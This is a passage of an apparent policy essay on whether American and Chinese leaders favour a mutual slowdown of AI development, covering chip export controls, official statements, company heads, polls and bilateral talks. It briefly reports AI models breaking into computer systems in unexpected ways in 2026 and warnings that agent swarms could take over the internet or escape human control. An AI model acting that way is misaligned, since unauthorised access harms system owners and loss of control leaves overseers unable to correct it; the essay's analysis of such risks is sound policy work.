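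The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened in the break-ins of 2026. So at least some officials treat unauthorised behaviour by AI as a problem that companies should fix. They can hold that view without believing that a superintelligence could permanently escape control, let alone that only slower development would prevent it.

Trump's language about AI also softened a little. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes his speech on 19 November to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that people had to manage carefully. He also said the United States opposed, and would not allow, any "globalist regulation" or anything else that would "control or stifle" the technology.

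That is the closest he has come to rejecting mutual restraint, because a treaty with China would be a form of international regulation. The setting makes it harder to interpret, because Xi Jinping was chairing the meeting and Trump was negotiating trade with several of the governments represented there. Even if he had wanted limits on AI, he would have had reasons not to say so there.

His use of the word "superintelligence" could also mislead readers. On 29 September he told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their letters and most other documents. When he calls the United States the world leader in superintelligence, he means the kind of AI that American companies already sell. His promise to protect it is therefore not evidence of what he thinks about a ban on systems far more capable than humans, which nobody has built yet.

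Other senior officials have supported particular rules but not a slower pace. In a CNBC interview after the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent welcomed an understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi that humans should take part in major military decisions, but said it had nothing to do with competition. He described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

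No senior American official appears to have said publicly that the United States would be better off if both countries slowed down. The two governments have agreed to talk about AI risks, but an official can favour talks without wanting a limit. Officials have reason to hide their views, so the lack of such a statement is weaker evidence of what they believe. Still, Trump and Bessent have both given reasons for staying ahead that would apply even if China kept its promises.

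Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" in early October. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The choice of Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it suggests that the White House now sees AI as a security matter as well as an industry. But an intelligence chief might be as interested in learning China's secrets as in the dangers of American models.

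### Selling chips to a rival

A government that really thought the first country to build superintelligence would rule the world wouldn't let its companies sell its rival the chips to build it. Yet in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the American government taking a quarter of the revenue. The H200 was not Nvidia's best chip, but it was far better than the ones Nvidia had previously been allowed to sell there.

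The sales make more sense in the commercial race described in the action plan. If winning means having the largest share of the world's AI industry, a Chinese company that buys American chips is a customer. Huang had long argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States. Mint's *How America's dizzying AI strategy plays into China's hands* says the administration began by promoting chip exports widely, whereas President Biden had restricted them. Trump may also have wanted the revenue, or something to offer Beijing in trade talks.

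None of these motives concerns mutual restraint, since selling chips to the follower speeds up its AI development. But the sales suggest that Trump thinks the prize for coming first is smaller than his slogan implies. In the models, a smaller prize makes it easier to keep an agreement, but a leader who sees AI as an ordinary industry has little reason to want one.

The permission seems to have done the United States little harm so far. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind. But Trump couldn't have relied on low orders when he allowed the sales, so the low orders do little to reconcile his decision with a race for a decisive advantage.

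The administration was also slow to close a larger gap in its controls. Chinese companies that can't import the best American chips can rent them in data centres abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such rentals could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow China to buy.

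The Commerce Department announced in early 2025 that it would replace Biden's worldwide limits on chip exports and would not enforce them in the meantime, but it didn't issue a replacement until 16 November 2026. Over those months, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. This may have been incompetence or a favour to Nvidia, but a government that thought falling behind could be fatal wouldn't behave this way.

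### The November rule

The new rule is much closer to what such a government would do. Barik explains in *Why US is tightening AI chip restrictions amid the Nvidia-China controversy* that foreign data centres now need American permission to receive certain advanced chips if they provide a lot of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China. Existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the administration sees a high risk that the chips will end up in China.

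The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips that a leading laboratory might use to train a model. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts, which suggests that it was meant to slow down China's AI laboratories rather than its whole internet industry.

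The timing suggests other reasons for the rule. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huang had resigned from Nvidia on 12 November amid allegations of an affair with a Chinese spy. Beijing denies that the woman was a spy. She had worked for Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The administration was under pressure to look tough. It issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, and the Korea Times notes that he often threatens China's technology companies before meeting Xi.

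Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If Trump gives up the rule there in exchange for a better tariff deal, it will look like a bargaining chip. If he keeps it even though doing so hurts trade, that will be better evidence that he wants to hold back Chinese AI.

The rule also shows that the administration is divided. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) repeats a CNN report that Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier in November. Bessent later played down their differences over chips and said everyone was following the president's instructions. But the Commerce Department itself said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, even though Commerce is responsible for export controls. That makes the leaked account more believable than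 Bessent's reassurance.

By August, before the scandal, officials were already warning that Chinese laboratories were stealing American technology and quickly closing the gap, and the administration was considering a ban on Chinese models, according to Mint. The administration now seems to value its lead more than it did when it approved the H200. But it hasn't reversed that decision, and its new concern is that China will get ahead, not that both countries are moving too fast.

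### Congress

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a race to AGI. The commission can't speak for Congress, so this shows only what its own members thought at the time. The call also came before the break-ins of 2026, and some members of Congress now want something very different.

Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in November that the top priority in Congress should be to control the leading laboratories, urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have also proposed a ban. Ansari didn't make her pause conditional on China joining. She may think the danger is great enough for the United States to stop alone, or she may have left the question of China for later.

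House Republican leaders are closer to Trump's position. Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI needed some guardrails so that it "doesn't run away", but that the United States must not lose its edge. He also opposed an emergency moratorium, as MundoNow's *Trump Rejects Slowing AI Development Despite Growing Warnings* (2026) reports. Like Trump, he was discussing what the United States should do by itself.

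Slowing down China has more support in Congress. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) describes a bill by Representative Michael Lawler, a Republican, to extend export controls to rented computing power. The House passed it before the administration issued its own rule. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China. Many legislators have been more willing than the president to give up chip sales in order to stay ahead.

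Someone could support denying China chips in order to win, or to lengthen the American lead so that American companies have time to be careful. It's hard to tell from these bills alone which reason their supporters have, or whether they would like a treaty.

Democrats also have an electoral reason to call for limits. Former president Barack Obama advised them in September to make AI a campaign issue, and their leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, arranged a meeting about it. Their concern may be sincere, but giving a speech about reckless technology companies is much easier than making a deal with Beijing, which opponents could attack as weakness. The Straits Times expects no major safety law or global cooperation until a serious incident occurs.

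### The companies

Unlike most company heads, Dario Amodei has said what he wants from China. In "We Must Pace the Frontier" he warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. According to the Straits Times, he asked companies to slow down together and accept outside scrutiny, democratic governments to coordinate safety standards, and negotiators to approach "authoritarian powers" such as China.

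He wants China involved because he thinks democracies can slow down without it only as far as the American lead allows. His position isn't deadlock, because he sees a benefit in both countries slowing down. But he fears an authoritarian victory enough to keep going if China does.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed with Amodei that a slower pace is needed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported his call, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that he agreed. They risked very little by saying so, because the slowdown would start only when every competitor joined. A company that trails the leaders might even gain if the leaders had to wait.

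David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former chief adviser on AI, suspected commercial motives. He accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect established companies from newer competitors. He also pointed out that the companies could face enormous legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He said that if they were frightened by their own models, they could slow down without anybody's permission.

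Trump made almost the opposite complaint, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rules can hardly both entrench the leading companies and bankrupt them. Sacks has the better argument, because a company can believe that its technology is dangerous and also expect to profit from rules against it. But his advice that a company slow down on its own doesn't address the problem Amodei described, that a careful company loses business to a careless one.

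Huang had the clearest financial reason to oppose a slowdown. His company, Nvidia, sells chips to most of the companies in the race, which would need fewer chips if they trained new models more slowly. He dismissed the dangers as overblown. He also argued for selling more chips to China. Those sales would benefit Nvidia, so his argument is poor evidence about American interests, though he may be right.

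In an August 2026 essay quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". This approach would restrain only China, which has strong reason to refuse it.

In November, a senior colleague of his, Meta's chief AI officer Alexandr Wang, sounded more worried. Wang wrote in an essay that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. In 2025 he had helped write *Superintelligence Strategy*, which relied on threats of sabotage to restrain China. Now he said AI researchers would have to leave the "default path", though VOA's report mentions no call from him for a pause. Ansari called for a pause when she shared Wang's essay.

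### What the public thinks

Americans are more worried about AI than their president is. An NBC News poll reported by MundoNow in September 2026 found that 70 per cent were more concerned than excited about it. Other surveys have asked about particular dangers or policies, and Roussel and colleagues report these results:

| Poll | What it found |
|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction |
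| Poll on the 2023 call for a pause | About 60 per cent supported pausing AI development for six months |
| Future of Life Institute, supported by a Reuters/Ipsos poll | 64 per cent thought superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable |

The institute campaigns for a ban, so there is reason to be cautious about its own poll, but Reuters and Ipsos have no such stake. The wording of the questions matters more, because few people would say that a company should build something before anyone can show that it is safe. As reported, none of the questions mentions China, so the polls don't show how many Americans would still support a pause if China kept developing AI, or if it promised to stop too.

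Americans could be much more willing to support a slowdown in AI if China slowed down too. In the early 1980s about seven in ten Americans supported a nuclear freeze with the Soviet Union, but support fell sharply when pollsters asked about a freeze that only the United States would observe. The House passed a resolution in favour of a mutual freeze in 1983, but Reagan never agreed to one. Even if polls confirmed popular support for mutual restraint on AI, that support wouldn't necessarily change what a president did.

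Some of the concern about AI is about data centres rather than losing control of the technology. The Associated Press reports that in towns where companies want to build them, people in both parties complain about lost farmland, water supplies and electricity bills. Politicians from both parties have distanced themselves from the projects, but Trump kept supporting them in an election year. That could have lost him votes, so it is better evidence than his slogans that he wants AI to develop quickly. If local opposition blocks enough data centres, it will slow AI development in the United States without any promise from China to slow down too.

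## What leaders in China believe, and whether China is racing

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the trailing country often decides whether a mutual pause is possible, so what Chinese leaders believe matters at least as much as what American leaders believe. Their beliefs are also harder to find out. CNN soon heard about it when two members of Trump's cabinet argued about chips, but reporters hardly ever hear about arguments in the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Chinese Communist Party. Outsiders have to rely on what the party publishes and what the government does.

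### What Xi told the Politburo

The fullest public account of Xi Jinping's views on AI comes from a Politburo study session on 25 April 2025. The Politburo holds these sessions roughly every six weeks, each on a single subject, and an outside expert lectures before Xi speaks. It had devoted only one earlier session to AI, in 2018. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists, the most detailed public account of each AI session came from the state news agency, Xinhua. Xinhua's accounts are summaries, and outsiders can't compare them with what Xi said.

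Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), translated by CSET, reports that Xi called AI a strategic technology and told his colleagues to face China's shortcomings. He wanted breakthroughs in basic theory and tools, with a focus on advanced chips and the basic software AI runs on. Four days later he visited a Shanghai incubator with more than 100 companies and said AI was entering "a phase of explosive growth" (Xinhua's *Xi inspects AI industry in Shanghai, calling for its development* (2025)).

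He also warned the Politburo of "unprecedented risks and challenges". He asked for faster work on laws and ethical rules, and for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of dangers and respond to emergencies. But he didn't suggest developing AI more slowly until those systems were ready. He wanted faster development and faster regulation, and Xinhua's summary leaves open which should take priority if they conflict.

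Xi wants China to get ahead in AI in every version of his remarks, but how competitive he sounds depends on the translation. In CSET's translation, he wants China to "win superiority" in AI. In the translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, he wants it to "seize the initiative and gain the advantage". *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025), an article in the state-run China Daily, says the country sought a "first-mover advantage". "Superiority" suggests a struggle for dominance, while a government might want a first-mover advantage in an ordinary industry such as electric cars.

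Official English reports are a poor substitute for the Chinese ones. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the account of the earlier session notes in its introduction that state media gave considerably less detail in English, as they often do.

### Which dangers do they have in mind?

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a warning about AI *anquan* could refer to a system that escapes human control, a cyberattack or a chatbot that criticises the party. A 2024 party resolution on reform called for a new system to oversee AI *anquan*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, translate this in The Wire China as an "AI security oversight system". Other translators write "safety", which makes it sound much more like a response to the dangers that worry supporters of a pause.

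"Controllable" has a similar problem. When Xi told the Politburo that China's chips and software should be "autonomously controllable", he meant that no foreign government should be able to cut China off from them. Later in the same speech he asked for AI itself to be controllable, which is closer to what Western safety researchers mean.

Some officials are clearly worried about the party's grip on power. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has warned that uncontrolled misuse of AI could threaten political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure, according to Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*, a Bulgarian report that draws on Bloomberg. This danger comes from people using AI against the state, and censorship and better cyber defences would do more to counter it than an agreement with the United States to slow down. So a leader could worry a great deal about AI and still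 see no gain in a mutual pause.

Xi came closer to voicing a fear of losing control of AI when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He said the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and always keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. But "human control" could mean several things, and a promise to have a person approve every nuclear launch would satisfy one of them without slowing any company's research.

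Xi was also speaking to a foreign president at a summit he was hosting, so he may have chosen words that would sound responsible abroad. When he opened the APEC meeting the day before, he talked about AI mainly as a source of growth (AFP's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*). But he had asked his own colleagues for controllable AI at the Politburo session 19 months earlier, which makes it less likely that his concern was only meant for a foreign audience.

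Foreigners' accounts of what Xi says in private aren't necessarily more reliable. After the two presidents met in Washington in September 2026, Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like his term "super intelligence". Mint reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, and said only that it respected the American wording.

### Has anyone in Beijing called for a slowdown?

No Chinese leader appears to have said publicly that China would be better off if both countries slowed down. Two statements come fairly close.

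The Economist reported in August 2024 that the party, in a study guide to that year's resolution, had told its officials to give up unrestrained growth that sacrificed safety. The guide was for officials in China, so the party had little reason to write it for effect abroad. But it set no limit on AI development, and a general instruction to balance growth and safety is much weaker than a decision to slow down.

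The other came from Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, who told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that a driver can't press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. He also warned against disorderly competition between countries. His comparison supports safety measures, but as a way to make going fast possible.

China's proposals for international rules have the same emphasis. In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke quote its call to "fully unleash the potential of AI" while keeping it safe, reliable, controllable and fair. Beijing also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi promoted at that year's APEC summit in South Korea. The organization would set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Liberal.gr's *Ο Σι Τζινπίνγκ θέλει η Κίνα να αποτελέσει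 «αντίβαρο»*. It is meant to spread the technology as well as regulate it.

| Statement | On risk | On pace |
|---|---|---|
| Party study guide, 2024 | Growth must not sacrifice safety | Criticises unrestrained growth, but sets no limit |
| Ding at Davos, January 2025 | AI needs working brakes | Brakes make speed possible |
| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | "Unprecedented risks" | Wants faster breakthroughs |
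| Action plan, July 2025 | AI should be safe and controllable | Wants to unleash its potential |
| Foreign Ministry, September 2026 | Warns against "fearmongering" | Rejects the American call to slow down |
| Xi to Trump, November 2026 | AI must stay under human control | Nothing reported |

When Amodei published his essay in September 2026, China's Foreign Ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, and said that AI development should be open and inclusive (NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*). Global Times, a party newspaper, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Its writers said the real aim was to slow China's AI, preserve American dominance and shut China out of global governance, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, a Russian report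 that draws on the Washington Post.

It isn't clear how much of the ministry's reply was about a slowdown. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) points out that Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) describes the ministry as responding to that part of the essay. Any Chinese government would object to a proposal that asked it to slow down and also denied it chips, so the reply is weak evidence of whether Beijing would accept equal limits without new chip controls.

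But Beijing could have offered a joint slowdown itself, on condition that the United States lifted its controls. Like Trump, it may see too little gain in a slowdown or doubt that the other side would comply. It may also not want a slowdown that would keep it behind.

### Rules that leave the laboratories alone

China has regulated AI earlier and more strictly than the United States, but its main rules cover what companies offer to the public. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment before it launches a chatbot that could influence public opinion, and it must keep the chatbot's answers within political limits. A company that trains a powerful model and uses it only in its own laboratory falls outside these rules. The rules are therefore a poor precedent for a pause, which would have to limit what laboratories do.

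Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that the government has been working on a broader AI law since mid-2023, but that China still had no general AI law when they wrote in 2025. In February 2025, leading Chinese researchers and policy specialists set up the China AI Safety and Development Association with government support, as China's counterpart to institutes such as Britain's AISI. The association's founding framework calls for cooperation to prevent substantial risks from AI.

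These rules show that Beijing will burden its own companies when it sees a danger. So far it has done so mainly to protect its political control. According to Vesti.bg, the leadership treats security at home and competition abroad as separate matters, and isn't yet willing to accept outside limits on development.

### Where the effort goes

China's main AI policy is to spread the use of the technology across the economy. In August 2025, the government set targets for its "AI+" initiative, including more than 70 per cent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027. Transformer reports that the plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. The country's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

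China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI in a line about exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer calls the wording cautious and says it doesn't commit the government to a particular approach. The Chinese term is also less dramatic than the English one, since it can mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which might describe today's chatbots.

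In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Amadori, Behrens and colleagues see signs that Beijing is becoming more interested in the race. They say the government has announced a 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) investment in AI and robotics. The announcement came from Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank. It planned to lend the money over five years to companies throughout the industry, which is quite different from funding one laboratory to build a superintelligence.

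A state project of that kind would need an enormous number of chips in one place or under one authority. Transformer reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

Beijing's chip policy also suggests that Chinese leaders expect a long competition. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. If Chinese leaders thought the first superintelligence might arrive within two or three years and decide the competition, they would want every good chip they could get. They seem willing to lose some speed now so that China depends less on the United States later. They lose less speed than the order suggests, though, because Chinese laboratories still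 rent American chips abroad and Beijing doesn't seem to have stopped them.

The government also supports open models, even though American companies can download them. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke expect this support to continue because the models win China goodwill and encourage people elsewhere to build on its technology. The policy makes sense in a contest for customers and influence, but it would be strange for a government that believed its best model might soon give it power over every rival. If Beijing ordered China's leading laboratories to stop publishing their models, that would be good evidence that its view had changed.

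### Is the race an American story?

In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a 2026 book chapter, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the race for AI dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. He writes that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but almost everyone promoting this one is in the West. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

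In April 2026 he developed the argument with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim in "When the Chips Are Down", a paper about how technology companies have used the idea of a race. Transformer's article, written by one of the four, draws on the paper. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Companies have since cited China when seeking military contracts, looser rules or permission to train on copyrighted work.

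Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that in 2021 and 2022, the US government's worries shifted from the misuse of advanced AI in general to China in particular.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors give good reasons to distrust what American companies say about China, but a claim can be true even if a company profits from it, so the evidence from China matters more. Chinese plans and spending don't look like a state project to build AGI. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, most of the government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and see current methods as a promising step towards it but probably not enough.

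The US government has no Manhattan Project for AGI either, and its 2025 action plan was largely about commercial success. Yet American companies are plainly racing, with the government's encouragement. The lack of a state project in China therefore doesn't show that nobody there is racing.

China's restraint might also reflect the resources it has. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, says that spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry and plenty of specialised data. Transformer adds that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so relying entirely on computing power wouldn't make sense for them. Kyle Chan of Brookings attributes Chinese companies' focus on efficiency and adoption to these constraints as well as to Beijing's priorities. It is therefore hard to tell from China's behaviour whether it doesn't want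 to race or lacks the means to. The difference would matter if China began to make enough good chips of its own.

Ó hÉigeartaigh may be right about China but too hopeful about cooperation. Leaders who see AI as an ordinary technology have less reason both to race for superintelligence and to accept a pause. In the earlier example from Roussel and colleagues, the follower joins a mutual pause once the harm from losing control reaches about 1.57. Halving the value of coming first would lower that threshold to about 0.29. But a leader who sees AI as ordinary technology would probably reject the model's 15 per cent risk of losing control, and a pause would delay the economic growth that Beijing most wants from AI.

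Ó hÉigeartaigh recognises a related problem when he asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if the governments had held vastly different ideas of what the bomb could do. If Washington thinks a negotiation is about the future of the world and Beijing thinks it is about an industry, each may see the other's demands as a sign of bad faith.

American talk of a race could also change Chinese minds. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its plan, "Winning the Race". A Chinese participant said there that its opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

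### The companies that do want superintelligence

Some Chinese executives talk about AGI much as their American competitors do. When Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced the company's path to superintelligence in September 2025, he described AGI as only the beginning. He said AI would first learn from people, then act on their behalf, and finally improve itself until it surpassed them. The last stage resembles the intelligence explosion that worries supporters of restraint. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have also said they want to build AGI.

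Their budgets are small relative to their ambitions. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Alibaba plans to spend more than $53 billion over three years, but that covers a cloud business that would need data centres even if nobody built a superintelligence. Wu, like American executives, also had customers and shareholders to impress.

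Even so, these companies matter. Their best models are only months behind the American ones, despite their smaller budgets. Because each company has to keep up with the others, they could end up in a race that their government never chose. If Beijing wanted to stop them, it could probably do so more easily than Washington could stop OpenAI, since it controls the licences, much of the finance and the careers of the people involved.

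The Chinese state already closely watches the people who run its leading AI companies. Amadori and colleagues cite reports that Beijing told leading AI executives and researchers to avoid travel to the United States because officials feared that they might reveal confidential information or that the Americans might detain them as bargaining chips. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, point out that nobody has yet seen the kind of secrecy and controls around AI that surrounded nuclear weapons. The travel warning is a small step in that direction, though a government might issue one to protect any valuable industry.

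### Could China be racing by another route?

William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou of CSET argued in a 2025 report on Wuhan that Westerners miss China's pursuit of AGI because they look for a copy of OpenAI. Wuhan is putting AI into its factories, shops and public services, where it can learn from the physical world. They see this as an alternative route to AGI. If they are right, the AI+ initiative is weak evidence against a Chinese pursuit of AGI, because spreading AI through the economy could be part of that pursuit.

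This fits what some leading Chinese scientists believe. Transformer reports that Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. He thinks AI will need a body that can act in the world. The institute has state support, and in 2023 Zhu urged the government to treat AGI as seriously as the programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. In April that year the Politburo said, in a single sentence, that China should attach importance to developing general AI and guard against risks.

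Xi has also used language that recalls that programme. In *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), Xinhua's official English account of the Politburo session, he said China must use its "new system for mobilizing the resources nationwide". The older version of this phrase refers to how China built the bomb. But he then said the country should give priority to practical applications, and the technologies he singled out were chips and software.

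Chen Yixin sounded more like the American officials who talk of a race. In an article for China Cyberspace, a magazine published under the country's internet regulator, he called AI a new arena of strategic rivalry between great powers and complained that some countries used national security as an excuse to deny others advanced technology. Chen probably wrote the article before Amodei's essay came out, since the two appeared on the same weekend, although The Insider treats it as a response. The timing suggests that a senior security official already saw AI this way. The article also weakens the claim that only Westerners talk about a race, but Chen's quoted complaint is about access to technology, not about who will build superintelligence first.

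A large AI project would be as hard to hide in China as in the United States. Advanced chips are already scarce there, and foreign intelligence agencies would probably notice if the state took them from Alibaba or DeepSeek. A modest research programme on brain-like or embodied AI would be much easier to miss, though nobody knows whether it would work.

Judging by the public evidence, China is probably not running a crash programme for superintelligence now, but the evidence doesn't show that China has no interest in getting there first. Beijing could also change course quickly, because it has capable companies and the power to combine their resources. An American official can plan for that possibility without having been swayed by company lobbying, but should admit that the change hasn't happened yet.

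### Scientists and the leadership

Concern about catastrophic risks is easier to find among China's scientists than among its leaders. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, reported in August 2024 that this concern had spread within about two years from the fringe to leading researchers and policy advisers. A few scientists had already gone further than any official. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, joined Western scientists in Beijing to propose red lines for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

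Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, wrote in Time in August 2025 that the number of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI had more than doubled in a year. Concordia promotes this work and so has reason to present it favourably, but others can easily count the published papers.

Scientists have some access to China's top leaders. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured at the Politburo session in 2025, and Gao Wen of Peking University lectured at the one in 2018. According to Xinhua, Zheng made suggestions, but its summary doesn't include them, so he might have urged caution or asked for more chips. Some Western researchers meet worried Chinese colleagues at conferences, but the party decides who may attend, and scientists who disagree with its policies have good reason to keep quiet.

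Sheehan doesn't think the leadership has adopted the scientists' view that AI might escape control. He told Transformer that the party has long asked what the technology can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years, and that the AI+ plan fits this pattern. That puts the leaders closer to Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, than to Yao.

Surveys help only a little. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers who had taken their first degree in China gave a median of 28 years until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, compared with 76 years for those who had studied in the United States. If that difference had persisted, it would be hard to argue that Chinese experts are sceptical of AGI by temperament. But the survey predates modern chatbots, and many of the respondents no longer lived in China.

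Chinese people are much more enthusiastic about AI than Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban, educated and prosperous than the general population, and people may be careful about criticising a technology that the government promotes. The question was also about products rather than superintelligence. Still, Xi faces no visible public demand for a slowdown, and he might meet resistance if a pause led to job losses or slower growth.

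## What the two governments have agreed so far

An agreement between two governments is better evidence of their beliefs than a speech, because each accepts wording that the other can hold it to. But it shows only where their views overlap. A government that badly wanted a slower pace might still sign a vague text if its rival would accept nothing stronger. A government might also sign a promise that doesn't require it to give anything up, whatever it believes about AI.

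### Two steps under Biden

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. *Радио Китай* (2024), a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa that relays Chinese state radio's account, lists the subjects as technological risks, global governance and ways to support AI's development. The Chinese delegation said it was ready to work with the United States and others on a global framework, and complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. The talks produced no joint statement, and no second round followed before President Biden left office.

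That year each country co-sponsored the other's United Nations resolution on AI, but neither resolution limited AI development. In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Peru and agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. It was new for China, but the United States had made much the same promise with Britain and France in 2022.

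This is the two countries' firmest agreement on AI, and also one of the easiest to reach. Few leaders would want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them, so each government could accept the rule even if it wanted to race as hard as possible in everything else. The rule covers only the final decision. If an AI warning system mistook a rocket test for an attack, a person would still decide whether to launch, but based on a false alarm.

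### From Beijing to Washington

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit opens with a pledge to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* lists AI safety among the subjects on which people had hoped for progress, and describes the new channels for dialogue as promising but uncertain.

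Other assessments differ mainly in tone. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credits the summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, finds few major new deals of any kind and no change in the underlying competition. Both can be right, because the two countries can have a framework for talks and still compete as before.

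At a meeting on 20 September, ahead of Xi's state visit to Washington, economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China*, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

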